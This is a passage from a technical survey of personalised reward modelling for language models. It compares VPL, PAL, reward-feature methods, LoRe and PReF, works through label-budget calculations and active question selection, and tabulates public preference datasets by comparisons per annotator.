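These figures are win rates. Ordinary VPL lost almost all of its advantage on new devices, while the revised method kept most of it. But the two points match the two groups that the researchers created, and real users wouldn't divide so neatly. The groups also had different kinds of conversation, so the encoder may have learned to recognize subject matter instead of preferences. Koo and colleagues' formula also adds an adjustment that depends on z but not on the two responses. This adjustment could favour whichever response comes first, but not the more helpful one, which makes it hard to tell what produced the gains.

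### New kinds of user and longer histories

VPL's encoder can only represent a new user in terms of preferences it learned during training. Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated driving and robot-arm tasks by leaving one type of user out of training, then giving the encoder 30 labels from that type. Average accuracy was about 42% in both tasks, worse than guessing. In the robot-arm task, accuracy was 0% for one omitted type and 100% for another. The 0% suggests that the encoder confidently matched the new user to a type from training with the opposite preferences.

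VPL also did poorly on familiar types of user. Across six control tasks, it predicted between 50% and 75% of choices correctly, and a single reward function beat it in five of them. Kalra and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100% with the same user IDs, so the labels contained usable information. Part of the problem may be their version of VPL, which can only take a fixed number of labels. Large inputs sometimes made its encoder output undefined values. Kalra and colleagues call this posterior collapse too, but it is a numerical failure, not the reward model ignoring z. To avoid it in a task with five types of user, they cut the input to a single pair, which can't reliably separate them.

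More labels per user help only up to a point. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) reports strong results for VPL on personal questions, and suggests this may be partly because VPL could use 16 labels per user while the other methods had two or four. But in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), VPL's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80% as users supplied more labels. The paper concludes that methods like VPL struggle to use many examples.

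Evidence from real people is scarce. *PerSPL* (2026) tested VPL on 38 Chatbot Arena users, where it scored 64.9% for seen users with 25 labels each and 61.9% for unseen users with 12. Skywork-Reward V2, a general reward model with no personalisation, scored 80.3% and 76.9%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two scores were averaged over users differently and the models had different training. Still, VPL's knowledge of each user's past choices didn't make up for its weaker model of what people generally like.

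## PAL: each user as a blend of shared prototypes

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, describes each user by a few weights and fits them directly to that user's labels, without the encoder that VPL uses to turn labels into a list of numbers. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in a preprint, *PAL*, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) added theorems and further experiments in the published version. PAL needs user IDs. In the PAL experiments, new users typically supplied 10 to 40 pairs.

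### The ideal-point model

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that people judge options by their distance from an *ideal point*, the option they would like best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used such models to represent differing preferences. If user u has the ideal point v_u, then

P(a beats b) = h(‖x(b) − v_u‖² − ‖x(a) − v_u‖²),

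where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector and h is an increasing function with h(0) = ½. If h is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of −‖x(a) − v_u‖².

Suppose length is the only feature, and short, medium and long summaries lie at −1, 0 and 1:

| Ideal point | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −4 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | −4 | −9 |

The user at 0 likes medium summaries best, which a reward linear in length can't represent. This user is halfway between the other two. A mixture model whose only types were the users at 2 and −2 would have no type that ranks medium first, but an equal blend of the two ranks it first.

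PAL assumes that every user is a blend of this kind. Because distances between a language model's embeddings may not match what people regard as similar, PAL also learns a map f into a new space and measures distance there. In the version called PAL-A,

r_u(a) = −‖f(x(a)) − f(v_u)‖², where v_u = w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K.

The points p_1, …, p_K are *prototypes* that all users share. Each user u has their own weights w_u1, …, w_uK, which are nonnegative and add up to 1.

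In PAL-B, the ideal point depends on the prompt c:

r_u(a) = f(a) · v_u(c), where v_u(c) = w_u1 g_1(c) + … + w_uK g_K(c).

Here f takes the response without its prompt, and each prototype is a network g_k that turns a prompt into a direction. (Chen and colleagues write both rewards with the opposite sign, so that lower is better.) Multiplying out the formula shows that a user's reward is a weighted average of K shared reward functions, f(a) · g_k(c). For this reason, *LoRe* (2025) describes PAL-B as a special case of its own more general model. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more work to train well.

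### What a new user has to supply

All users share f and the prototypes. PAL-B added 1.6 million shared parameters to a frozen language model, OPT-350M, with one prototype and 2.4 million with two, while PAL-A added 1.6 million in both cases. Each user adds only K weights, which sum to 1, so only K − 1 are free. With two prototypes, users therefore differ in the model by a single number.

Training starts from random values and adjusts the shared parameters and every user's weights together. When a new user arrives, PAL freezes the shared parameters and fits only the new user's weights. With PAL-B and a logistic loss, this amounts to logistic regression with K inputs, each the reward gap under one prototype.

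The length example shows why a few labels can be enough. If the prototypes are at −2 and 2, a new user's ideal point must lie between them. A user who prefers a medium summary to a long one has an ideal point below 0.5. If the user makes no mistakes, each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so five labels narrow it from a width of 4 to 0.125. Without prototypes, the ideal point could be anywhere in a space with thousands of dimensions.

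Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for PAL-A. Let D be the number of dimensions of the embedding, N the number of seen users and m the number of pairs each of them labels. The theorem assumes that:

- f is linear, and the embedding of a response already includes its prompt
- K is smaller than both N and D
- both responses in every pair come independently and uniformly from a sphere of radius 1
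- the loss lies between 0 and 1 and can't change too abruptly, and the shared parameters have limited size.

With high probability, the fitted model's expected loss for seen users then exceeds that of the best possible PAL model by at most about

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The terms D² and KD come from learning the shared parameters, and all Nm labels help to reduce them. The remaining term, KN/(Nm) = K/m, comes from learning each user's weights, so only that user's own labels reduce it. Once N is at least about D², the limit is roughly √(K/m), and the pairs needed per user grow in proportion to K. An earlier result by Canal and colleagues (2022), without prototypes, gives √(D/m).

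For unseen users from the same population, who also label m pairs each, the corresponding limit is

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m).

The first part depends on how many people were in the training data. Collecting more pairs from each of them doesn't reduce it.

The condition on N is hard to meet when D is large, since D² is 256 for 16 dimensions but about 17 million for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA 7B. PAL may well work with fewer users, because these are upper limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The comparison is also with the best PAL model, which may be poor if no blend of K prototypes describes real users.

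### Too few pairs make a diverse model worse

Chen and colleagues first tested PAL-A on simulated users whose ideal points were random blends of a few true prototypes. The users compared pairs of random points, usually in 16 dimensions, and always picked the one closer to their ideal point. Models with several prototypes were about 7 percentage points more accurate than a model with one. The appendix lists 50 pairs per user for runs of this kind. An easier test used two dimensions and 100 users with 100 pairs each, and every user's ideal point was exactly one of three prototypes. Accuracy in that test rose from 72.2% with one learned prototype to 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three.

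The benefit depended on how many pairs each user had labelled. In another set of runs, 250 simulated users labelled between 20 and 1,000 pairs each. Accuracy rose with the number of pairs, but Chen and colleagues warn in the preprint that "without enough samples per user, learning diverse preferences can harm the performance". The published version omits this warning from its discussion of the same experiment.

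The paper plots the accuracies, but its text doesn't state how many pairs per user it takes before several prototypes stop doing worse than one. The smallest number tested was 20, so several prototypes must have done worse at 20 pairs per user or some larger number. These users really were blends of prototypes and never made mistakes. Real users do make mistakes, so they would probably need more pairs.

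A simple calculation shows how personalising can backfire. Suppose that 90% of users choose the longer of two summaries with probability 0.8, and the other 10% choose it with probability 0.2. A single model that always predicts "longer" is right 74% of the time. A personal model predicts whichever length the user has chosen more often so far:

| Labels from the user | Accuracy of the personal model |
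|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |

With one label, the personal model treats many slips as unusual tastes. A model that also accounted for how common each taste was would change its prediction only after two choices of "shorter" in a row, and on average it would never do worse than the single model. In VPL, the KL penalty can have this effect by pulling users towards the prior. PAL's training objective has no such term, and Chen and colleagues applied no penalty to users' weights in the experiments on summaries. They suggest giving a new user the average weights of all seen users, but only until labels arrive. Continuing to pull the weights towards that average would be a natural remedy for small samples.

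The number of pairs matters less for new users once the shared parameters are accurate. Chen and colleagues report training the model on 100 pairs per seen user, though the preprint's appendix appears to give 50. They then froze the shared parameters and gave the model between 5 and 100 pairs from each new simulated user. They report that about 40 pairs were enough to predict new users' choices roughly as well as those of seen users. The listed settings had five prototypes, which leaves four free weights per user, so 40 pairs is about ten per free weight.

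A larger simulation used statements expressing interest in subjects such as art or mathematics. It had four kinds of user, with 10,000 users of each kind and 75 to 1,000 answers per seen user. Accuracy approached 100% when the model had at least four prototypes and enough answers. Models with more prototypes needed more answers from each new user.

### Summaries relabelled by length

The main language experiment used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The training data came from the ten most active annotators, with at least 1,000 pairs each and about 2,100 on average. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, had replaced these annotators' labels with ones based on length, so that a majority of the ten always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one.

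As unseen users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other annotators with at least 100 pairs each and relabelled their data in the same way, assigning 70% of the annotators to prefer longer summaries. They used 10 pairs from each annotator to fit that annotator's weights. The comparison method, P-DPO, learns a separate representation of each seen user but treats all unseen users alike.

| | Seen users | Unseen users |
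|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, separate users | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A, two prototypes | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL-B therefore beat P-DPO by 1.7 points for seen users and 36 points for unseen users. The 1.7-point gain might come from the different underlying language model. The 36-point gain is mostly because PAL used ten labels from each unseen user and P-DPO used none. PAL-A's 73.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the longer summary would have been right for about 70% of the unseen users.

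The test also does not show that ten pairs are enough for real people, because the simulated preferences involve only one feature, there are exactly as many prototypes as groups, and a single label is enough to identify a user's group. Increasing the number of pairs from 10 to 100 raised PAL-B's accuracy only from 91.6% to 92.0%.

The preprint also reports a more realistic test, which used the annotators' real choices instead of the artificial ones. Extra prototypes had almost no effect on accuracy, even for people who had labelled a great many pairs. For the ten most active annotators, PAL-A predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. On the whole dataset, accuracy for seen users stayed between 60.7% and 61.0% with anywhere from one to ten prototypes.

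Chen and colleagues blame how the data were collected. The dataset's creators gave annotators a detailed rubric and kept only those who agreed with it often enough, which removed much of the disagreement that PAL could learn. But the model may also have been too weak to learn the disagreement that remained, because it used frozen embeddings. PAL-A with frozen embeddings did badly even on the relabelled summaries, scoring 52.9% with OPT-350M and 73.0% with another language model, DistilBERT.

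### Images with and without a colour filter

Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of more than 500,000 comparisons between AI-generated images. Its annotators also followed a rubric, and when different users in the training set judged the same pair, they agreed 94.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore used a single prototype. On test pairs that didn't overlap with the training data of PickScore, an earlier model, PAL-B was right 70.5% of the time and PickScore 68.0%. This is a good result for a network with about 6 million trained parameters, but it isn't evidence for modelling diversity, because with one prototype every user has the same reward function. The number of pairs per user also doesn't matter in this case.

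To create disagreement, the researchers split 234 users with more than 50 labels each into two groups. They added a red or blue filter to one image in a pair, so that one group always preferred red and the other blue. When they filtered every pair, PAL-B reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function.

### Users outside the prototypes

A weighted average lies between the points it averages. Suppose that one prototype represents a preference for long, blunt answers and the other a preference for short, gentle ones. Every blend then links length with bluntness, so no weights can describe a user who wants long, gentle answers. In PAL-A with a linear f, the closest ideal point for that user is halfway between the prototypes, which gives them answers of medium length and medium bluntness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't generalise to people outside the region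 that the prototypes span, and suggest adding prototypes over time.

Three prototypes would be enough to represent all four combinations of length and tone if they formed a triangle large enough to contain all four. Similarly, eleven prototypes can surround all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no tastes, while a mixture model needs 1,024 types. But each user then has ten free weights, one for each taste, so PAL saves labels only to the extent that people's tastes are correlated.

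The prototypes in such a case may not resemble any real person, and they may not be unique, since a larger triangle around the same users fits their choices equally well. In the length example, a user at 2 is 100% the prototype at 2 if the prototypes are at −2 and 2, but 83% the prototype at 3 if they are at −3 and 3. A developer who wants to know which preferences exist should therefore look at the seen users' fitted reward functions rather than treat the prototypes as groups. These functions estimate the distribution over reward functions, though Chen and colleagues prove only that PAL predicts choices well, not that it recovers this distribution.

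### Later comparisons

In 2025, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* tested PAL on real choices from 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. The researchers kept only users with at least five pairs, and only pairs on which several language models disagreed. They used half of the users for testing.

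| | Chatbot Arena, 3B model | Chatbot Arena, 8B model | PRISM, 3B model | PRISM, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, not personalised | 54.2% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |

PAL did better than VPL on Chatbot Arena and worse on PRISM. Both methods have margins of error of nearly 6 points on Chatbot Arena, so only PAL's 4-point deficit on PRISM with the larger model is reasonably clear. PAL's lead over the judge may not come from personalisation, because PAL was trained on data from these datasets and could learn what their users generally like.

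Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for PAL in *Personalized RewardBench*. They had a language model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that followed a list of what the user wanted and one that avoided it. PAL chose correctly 48.8% of the time for questions about art and entertainment, 49.3% for lifestyle and 51.5% for society, which is no better than guessing. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored between 57.5% and 60.9%, and VPL between 58.3% and 67.3%.

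The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues adapted PAL to predict each user's weights from a profile of their past questions instead of fitting them to labelled pairs. The result is therefore not a test of PAL as it was designed. If PAL had given everyone the same weights, it would have been a single reward function and might have scored about as well as the Bradley–Terry model. It scored roughly 10 points lower, which suggests that badly estimated weights can be worse than shared ones, although a flaw in the adaptation could also explain the gap.

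## Reward features: more users or more pairs per user

PAL models each user as a mix of shared prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In 2025, three research groups independently proposed a simpler, related method. A shared network scores every response on a set of *reward features*, and a user's reward for the response is a weighted sum of these scores. André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one version in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* and analyse how a developer should divide a fixed number of labels between users.

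### Fitting the features and the weights

With K features φ_1, …, φ_K, user u gives response a the reward

r_u(a) = w_u1 φ_1(a) + … + w_uK φ_K(a).

Weights can be positive or negative, so one user can like long responses and another can dislike them. Nobody has to decide in advance what the features stand for. Barreto and colleagues learn them from labels with user IDs:

1. Replace the final layer of a pretrained language model (Gemma 1.1 2B in their experiments) with K outputs, one per feature.
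2. Give every annotator K weights.
3. For each labelled pair, look up the weights of the annotator who labelled it and calculate the Bradley–Terry loss from that annotator's rewards.
4. Adjust the network and everybody's weights together to reduce the loss.
5. When a new user arrives, freeze the network and fit K new weights to that user's labels.

Step 5, called adaptation, is ordinary logistic regression, as in PAL-B. Its loss has no false minima, so the fit can't get stuck at a poor solution as EM can. The joint fit in step 4 might, because its loss isn't guaranteed to have this property.

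As in PAL, the annotators' fitted reward functions estimate the distribution of reward functions, but the weights alone have no fixed meaning. When each annotator has labelled only a few pairs, estimation error makes the annotators look more different from each other than they are.

### Dividing 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a reward model's average loss over a whole population, using d labels from each of n randomly chosen users. Barreto and colleagues scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and split its variance into two parts:

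- W, the within-user variance, is how much the loss varies from pair to pair for one user, averaged over users.
- B, the between-user variance, is how much users' average losses differ from one another.

The estimate then has a variance of (W/d + B)/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

[g + √(g² + 18gn(W/d + B))] / (3n), where g = ln(2/δ).

Extra pairs per user reduce only the contribution of W, while extra users reduce both contributions.

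For example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If a model mispredicts 28% of choices for half of the users and 72% for the other half, W is about 0.20 and B is about 0.05. A developer with a budget of 10,000 labels could spend it in these two ways:

| | 1 label from each of 10,000 users | 100 labels from each of 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Within-user part, W/(nd) | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
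| Between-user part, B/n | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| Variance of the estimate | 0.000025 | 0.00052 |
| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Limit on the error (95% confidence) | 0.014 | 0.075 |

Collecting 10,000 labels from 100 users gives about 21 times the variance of collecting one label from each of 10,000 users. The 100 users' labels are worth only about 480 labels from separate people, and more labels from the same users could never raise that above 500. If recruiting another user costs nothing extra, the variance for any fixed budget is lowest when every user labels one pair.

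### Why one label per user isn't enough to personalise

One label gives almost no information about an individual's weights. If K is 32, it rules out only about half of the possible directions in a 32-dimensional space. The calculation above is consistent with this because it takes the reward model as given and shows only how accurately a developer can measure the model's average loss, which may still be high.

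Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound for a model fitted to the data, which replaces g with ln(2C/δ), where C is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate. For a given C, one label per user is again best. But the theorem allows the same person to be sampled repeatedly, and if every person has K weights of their own, ln C grows roughly in proportion to K times the population size. The bound is therefore uninformative until the sample contains many more than K labels per person on average.

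They suggest getting round this by treating adaptation as part of making a prediction. The developer collects some labels from a user, fits that user's weights and tests the result on a further pair. The bound then covers only the shared network, but each user must provide more than one label. Suppose adaptation takes 30 pairs per user, and W and B are still 0.20 and 0.05. With one test pair per user, 10,000 labels cover 322 users and the variance is 0.00078. The best plan is about 11 test pairs from each of 244 users, which lowers the variance to 0.00028.

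Learning the features requires different data from measuring the average loss. If each annotator labels only one pair, almost any feature can fit all the labels perfectly, since each annotator can have a large positive or negative weight on it. When each annotator labels several pairs, the same weights have to fit all of that person's choices. This starts to constrain the features, and everyone's labels then help to determine the shared network. Ge and colleagues' result that two comparisons per user identify a population assumes that the features are already known.

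Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, had already separated the cost of learning features from the cost of fitting one person. Suppose that the K features are linear functions of a D-dimensional embedding, and that n seen users and one new user label d pairs each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy trained for the new user loses at most about

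√[(K²/d)(1 + D/n) + K/d]

in expected reward. The part containing D/n comes from learning the features, and more seen users reduce it. If D is 4,096, the factor 1 + D/n is 42 with 100 seen users and 2 with 4,096, after which extra users make little difference.

As in the bound for PAL, only the new user's own labels reduce the last term, K/d. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to √(K/d), which doesn't depend on the number of other users. Once the features are accurate, halving the error for one person therefore takes about four times as many pairs from that person.

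Their upper limit requires the seen users' weights to cover all K directions fairly evenly. If every annotator who likes long answers also likes blunt ones, and everyone else dislikes both, the network can combine length and bluntness into one feature, which leaves out the same users as PAL's two prototypes did. More labels from the same annotators wouldn't separate the two.

### Experiments with simulated raters

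Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters, who judged responses by 13 measurable properties, such as length, the proportion of adverbs and the number of words repeated from the prompt. Each rater liked or disliked each property and always chose the response with the higher total score. The model received only these choices. Training normally used 60 raters, with about 3,200 labels from each, and testing used 500 new raters.

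A single reward function predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 32 features.

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five pairs or fewer, personalising did worse than giving everyone the same reward function. With ten, it did 8 percentage points better, and most of the remaining gain came by 30, though the figure for 30 pairs is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The researchers explain that personalising does badly with few pairs because many combinations of 13 tastes fit a handful of answers. As in PAL, nothing pulls a new user's weights towards the average. Such a pull would probably have helped here, because these raters liked each property with probability 0.7.

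In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by learning the starting weights for adaptation. During training, they split each user's labels into two sets. They take a few steps from the shared starting weights to fit one set, then adjust the starting weights and the features to reduce the loss on the other. Users who are hard to fit count for more in this adjustment. A new user's weights move only a few steps from the starting weights, so a few labels can't change them much. Cai and colleagues report that their method consistently did better than the ones they compared it with.

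Barreto and colleagues compared several other ways of personalising with ten pairs per user. Fitting weights on the internal features of the single reward model gave 62.9%, which was no real improvement. They conclude that the network has to distinguish between raters when it learns its features. However, this method also had to fit 1,024 weights instead of 32. Two versions of the architecture from Park and colleagues, in which the new users' labels also had to train a small network, scored 55.4% and 52.4%. With 100 pairs per user, these scores rose only to 57.1% and 56.2%.

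They also put ten of a user's labelled pairs into the prompts of two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the user's preference in another pair. Both did about as well as guessing. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement of quality, which has little to do with adverbs or vowels. A further test supports this. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may use examples better.

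Personalising helped more when raters disagreed more. Two raters disagreed about a given property 12% of the time when each liked it with probability 0.94, and half the time when that probability was 0.5. As disagreement increased, the single reward function became much less accurate, while the accuracy of models with at least 32 features barely changed. If everyone has the same preferences, personal weights can't improve the best possible predictions and only add more numbers to estimate.

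Accuracy for new users also rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. However, the number of labels per rater stayed roughly constant, so the total number of labels rose about fivefold. The experiment shows that more data from more people helps, but it doesn't test whether a fixed number of labels should come from more raters or from more labels per rater.

In a final experiment, the researchers used published reward models in place of people, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one and adapted to the one left out, using 50 pairs. Their method matched or beat a single reward function in most cases. The reward models were trained on human choices, but each represents an average over many people. The researchers also kept only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, so the test contains more disagreement than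 a typical dataset.

### LoRe and PReF

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues tested a similar model on real people. The model restricts users' weights as PAL does, so it can't represent some users' preferences, but the restriction limits the damage from a few misleading labels. The table compares LoRe's accuracy for unseen users with that of a single reward function.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs per unseen user | Single function | LoRe |
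|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 86.4–93.1% | 93.3–96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | People | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | People | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | People | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM test was easy because each simulated user scored responses by a weighted average of ten reward models, as LoRe assumes, and each pair consisted of that user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses.

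On Reddit TL;DR, LoRe's gain over a single reward function shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each seen user supplied 50 more pairs, mainly because the single reward function improved. Part of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore come from LoRe making better use of a small dataset. The test also had only 20 seen and 20 unseen annotators.

The most surprising result is the 10-point gain on PRISM from about four pairs per person. Barreto and colleagues' model did worse than a single reward function with so few pairs, even though its simulated raters never made mistakes. LoRe's restricted weights may explain some of the difference. PRISM's 643 seen users should also help with learning the features, although each supplied only about four pairs too. PAL and VPL, trained on the same embeddings, scored 59.0% and 58.2% for unseen users.

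In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues call their version PReF. They first arrange the labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. They then use singular value decomposition, which approximates the table with a few underlying factors, to set initial values for the features and weights. Without this step, results varied much more between training runs. A penalty on large weights also made training more stable.

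The first step needs several users to label the same pairs, which few datasets provide. PRISM has no shared pairs, so the researchers had language models simulate 50 labels for each prompt. Using more than six features brought little improvement with 40 pairs per new user.

In another simulated dataset, each user had two traits, such as preferring concise or formal answers. GPT-4 answers chosen with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after 5 labels from the user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. These are win rates for whole responses, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table.

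PReF is also one of the few methods that researchers have tested on people from start to finish. Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 15 pairs of answers, which PReF used to estimate their weights. They then compared 15 personalised answers with ordinary answers from GPT-4o, and preferred the personalised ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came entirely from simulated users, so it's encouraging that they worked for real ones. Some of the preference could still come from changes that nearly everyone liked, rather than from personalisation. Showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would separate the two effects.

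### Choosing which questions to ask

All of these methods can use fewer labels by choosing pairs that reveal more about a new user. Liu and colleagues describe this as an experimental design problem, in which the developer chooses both the pairs and the annotators who label them.

PReF picks the pair for which its estimate of the user's reward gap is most uncertain. Let q be the list of feature gaps for a pair, and let w be the current estimate of the user's weights. After some answers, PReF calculates the matrix

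H = Σ σ′(w · q) qqᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the pairs asked so far, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. It then looks for a new pair with the largest value of qᵀH⁻¹q.

Suppose the features are length and bluntness, λ is 0.1, and a user has answered three questions about pairs that differ by 1 in length and not at all in bluntness. If w is still close to zero, σ′ is 0.25, so H has entries of 0.85 for length and 0.1 for bluntness. Another question about length has a value of 1/0.85, or about 1.2, while one about bluntness has a value of 10. PReF's next question is therefore about bluntness, and a language model writes two responses that differ in bluntness. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

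People may find it hard to compare two responses that have almost nothing in common, but the usual formulas treat pairs that differ greatly as especially informative, because a larger reward gap makes a mistake less likely. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this difficulty with an ideal-point model in which a user's judgement of an option gets noisier the further the option is from the user's ideal point. Suppose the noise parameter is 1 and the ideal point is one unit from the midpoint between two options, towards one of them. The user picks the closer option 73% of the time if the options are each one unit from the midpoint, but only 57% of the time if they are each 0.1 or 10 units from it.

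The method centres each question on the current estimate of the ideal point, varies the options along the direction where that estimate is least certain, and keeps them a moderate distance apart. These questions revealed simulated users' preferences faster than random questions did. The researchers also tried the method on Reddit TL;DR summaries, but with only one annotator.

Data from earlier users can also make questions more informative. If most people who wanted worked examples also wanted short sentences, an answer about one preference is evidence about the other. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a method that treats a new user as a mixture of earlier ones. It updates the mixture by Bayes' rule after each answer and uses it to choose further questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares this kind of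 belief model with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is a score for the final response. That score doesn't show which questions were useful, so reinforcement learning has to try a large share of the possible sequences of questions.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutor that has to give good answers while it is still learning what a student likes. For each of a student's 24 questions, the tutor shows answers in two of six teaching styles and records which one the student prefers. The method fits a mixture model to earlier students' choices and uses it as the prior for each new student's preferences. The researchers measure *regret*, here how far both answers fall short of the best available one, and subtract the shortfall that is unavoidable when a tutor must show two different styles.

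Compared with showing random pairs of styles, their method removed between 44% and 48% of this regret for students not used during development. That was a little over half the reduction possible with the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight. The result can't be converted into a number of questions saved, because a pair that reveals a lot about a student may include an answer the student dislikes. The students were also simulated by a language model. When two of the researchers guessed which answers the described students would prefer, their guesses matched the model's choices 74% and 73% of the time, and matched each other 70% of the time.

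Selecting the pairs the model is most uncertain about also makes the answers less useful for measuring accuracy, because the model's error rate on those pairs is likely to be higher than on ordinary pairs. A developer who selects pairs this way still needs some randomly chosen ones, preferably from many users, to measure how well personalisation works.

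## How many pairs per user real datasets contain

The personalised reward models in the last three sections mostly used between 2 and 50 pairs from each new user. Public datasets range from about one comparison per person to well over a thousand. One of the datasets with the most labels per person doesn't record who gave which label.

### Six public datasets

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset and compares it with PRISM and HH-RLHF. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, for which people held the same conversation with two chatbots at once and then compared them.

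| | Annotators | Comparisons | Comparisons per annotator | Annotator IDs | Several annotators per pair | Same person judges a pair twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Mean 1,473 | No | No | Unknown |
| Reddit TL;DR | At least 41 | About 179,000 | About 2,100 for the ten busiest | Yes | Some pairs | None reported |
| Chatbot Arena, early release | 13,383 | 33,000 | Mean 2.5 | Yes | No | None reported |
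| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | Median 19, mean 18 | Yes | No | Some, by accident |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | Median 67, mean 65 | Yes | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | None reported |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | About 24,000 | Mean 1.02 | Demographic data with each vote | No | None reported |

A comparison in PRISM is one turn of a conversation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked each participant for six conversations. Participants scored up to four responses from different language models in the first turn, and two responses from the model they had liked best in each later turn. Four scores give six preference pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because one careless score affects three of them. Two responses from the same model also tend to be alike, and Kirk and colleagues found smaller differences between their scores. Only the 8,011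 opening turns, about five per person, compare different models.

In each Community Alignment comparison, an annotator picks the best of four responses. Each choice gives three pairs, for a total of about 700,000, but doesn't show how the annotator would rank the other three responses. The mean and median per annotator are close in both PRISM and Community Alignment, so neither dataset depends on a few prolific annotators.

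HH-RLHF has many comparisons per annotator. While collecting it, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole dataset, those 20 people averaged about 6,800 comparisons each and the other 95 averaged about 360. Such long records would be ideal for fitting individual reward functions, but the published data doesn't link labels to annotators, so HH-RLHF counts as anonymous data despite its small number of annotators.

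*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists 179,000 samples for Reddit TL;DR next to the five busiest annotators, but the figure probably covers all annotators. Split among five people, it would be nearly 36,000 each, while the ten busiest averaged about 2,100 in the training data for PAL. Some pairs have labels from three people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the most common of the three labels matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

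HUMAINE participants judged the two chatbots on five dimensions, such as communication style and trust. All five judgements concern the same conversation, so the 119,890 judgements amount to about 24,000 comparisons. Participants could return for further sessions, but apparently few did. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports a larger count for the same project, with 174,000 votes and 33 chatbots instead of 28.

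### Which methods the data allow

HH-RLHF can be used only with methods for anonymous data, such as DPL and MixDPO. HUMAINE can be used with these too, and its demographic data allow comparisons between groups. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One comparison per person isn't enough to measure how much people of the same age differ from one another.

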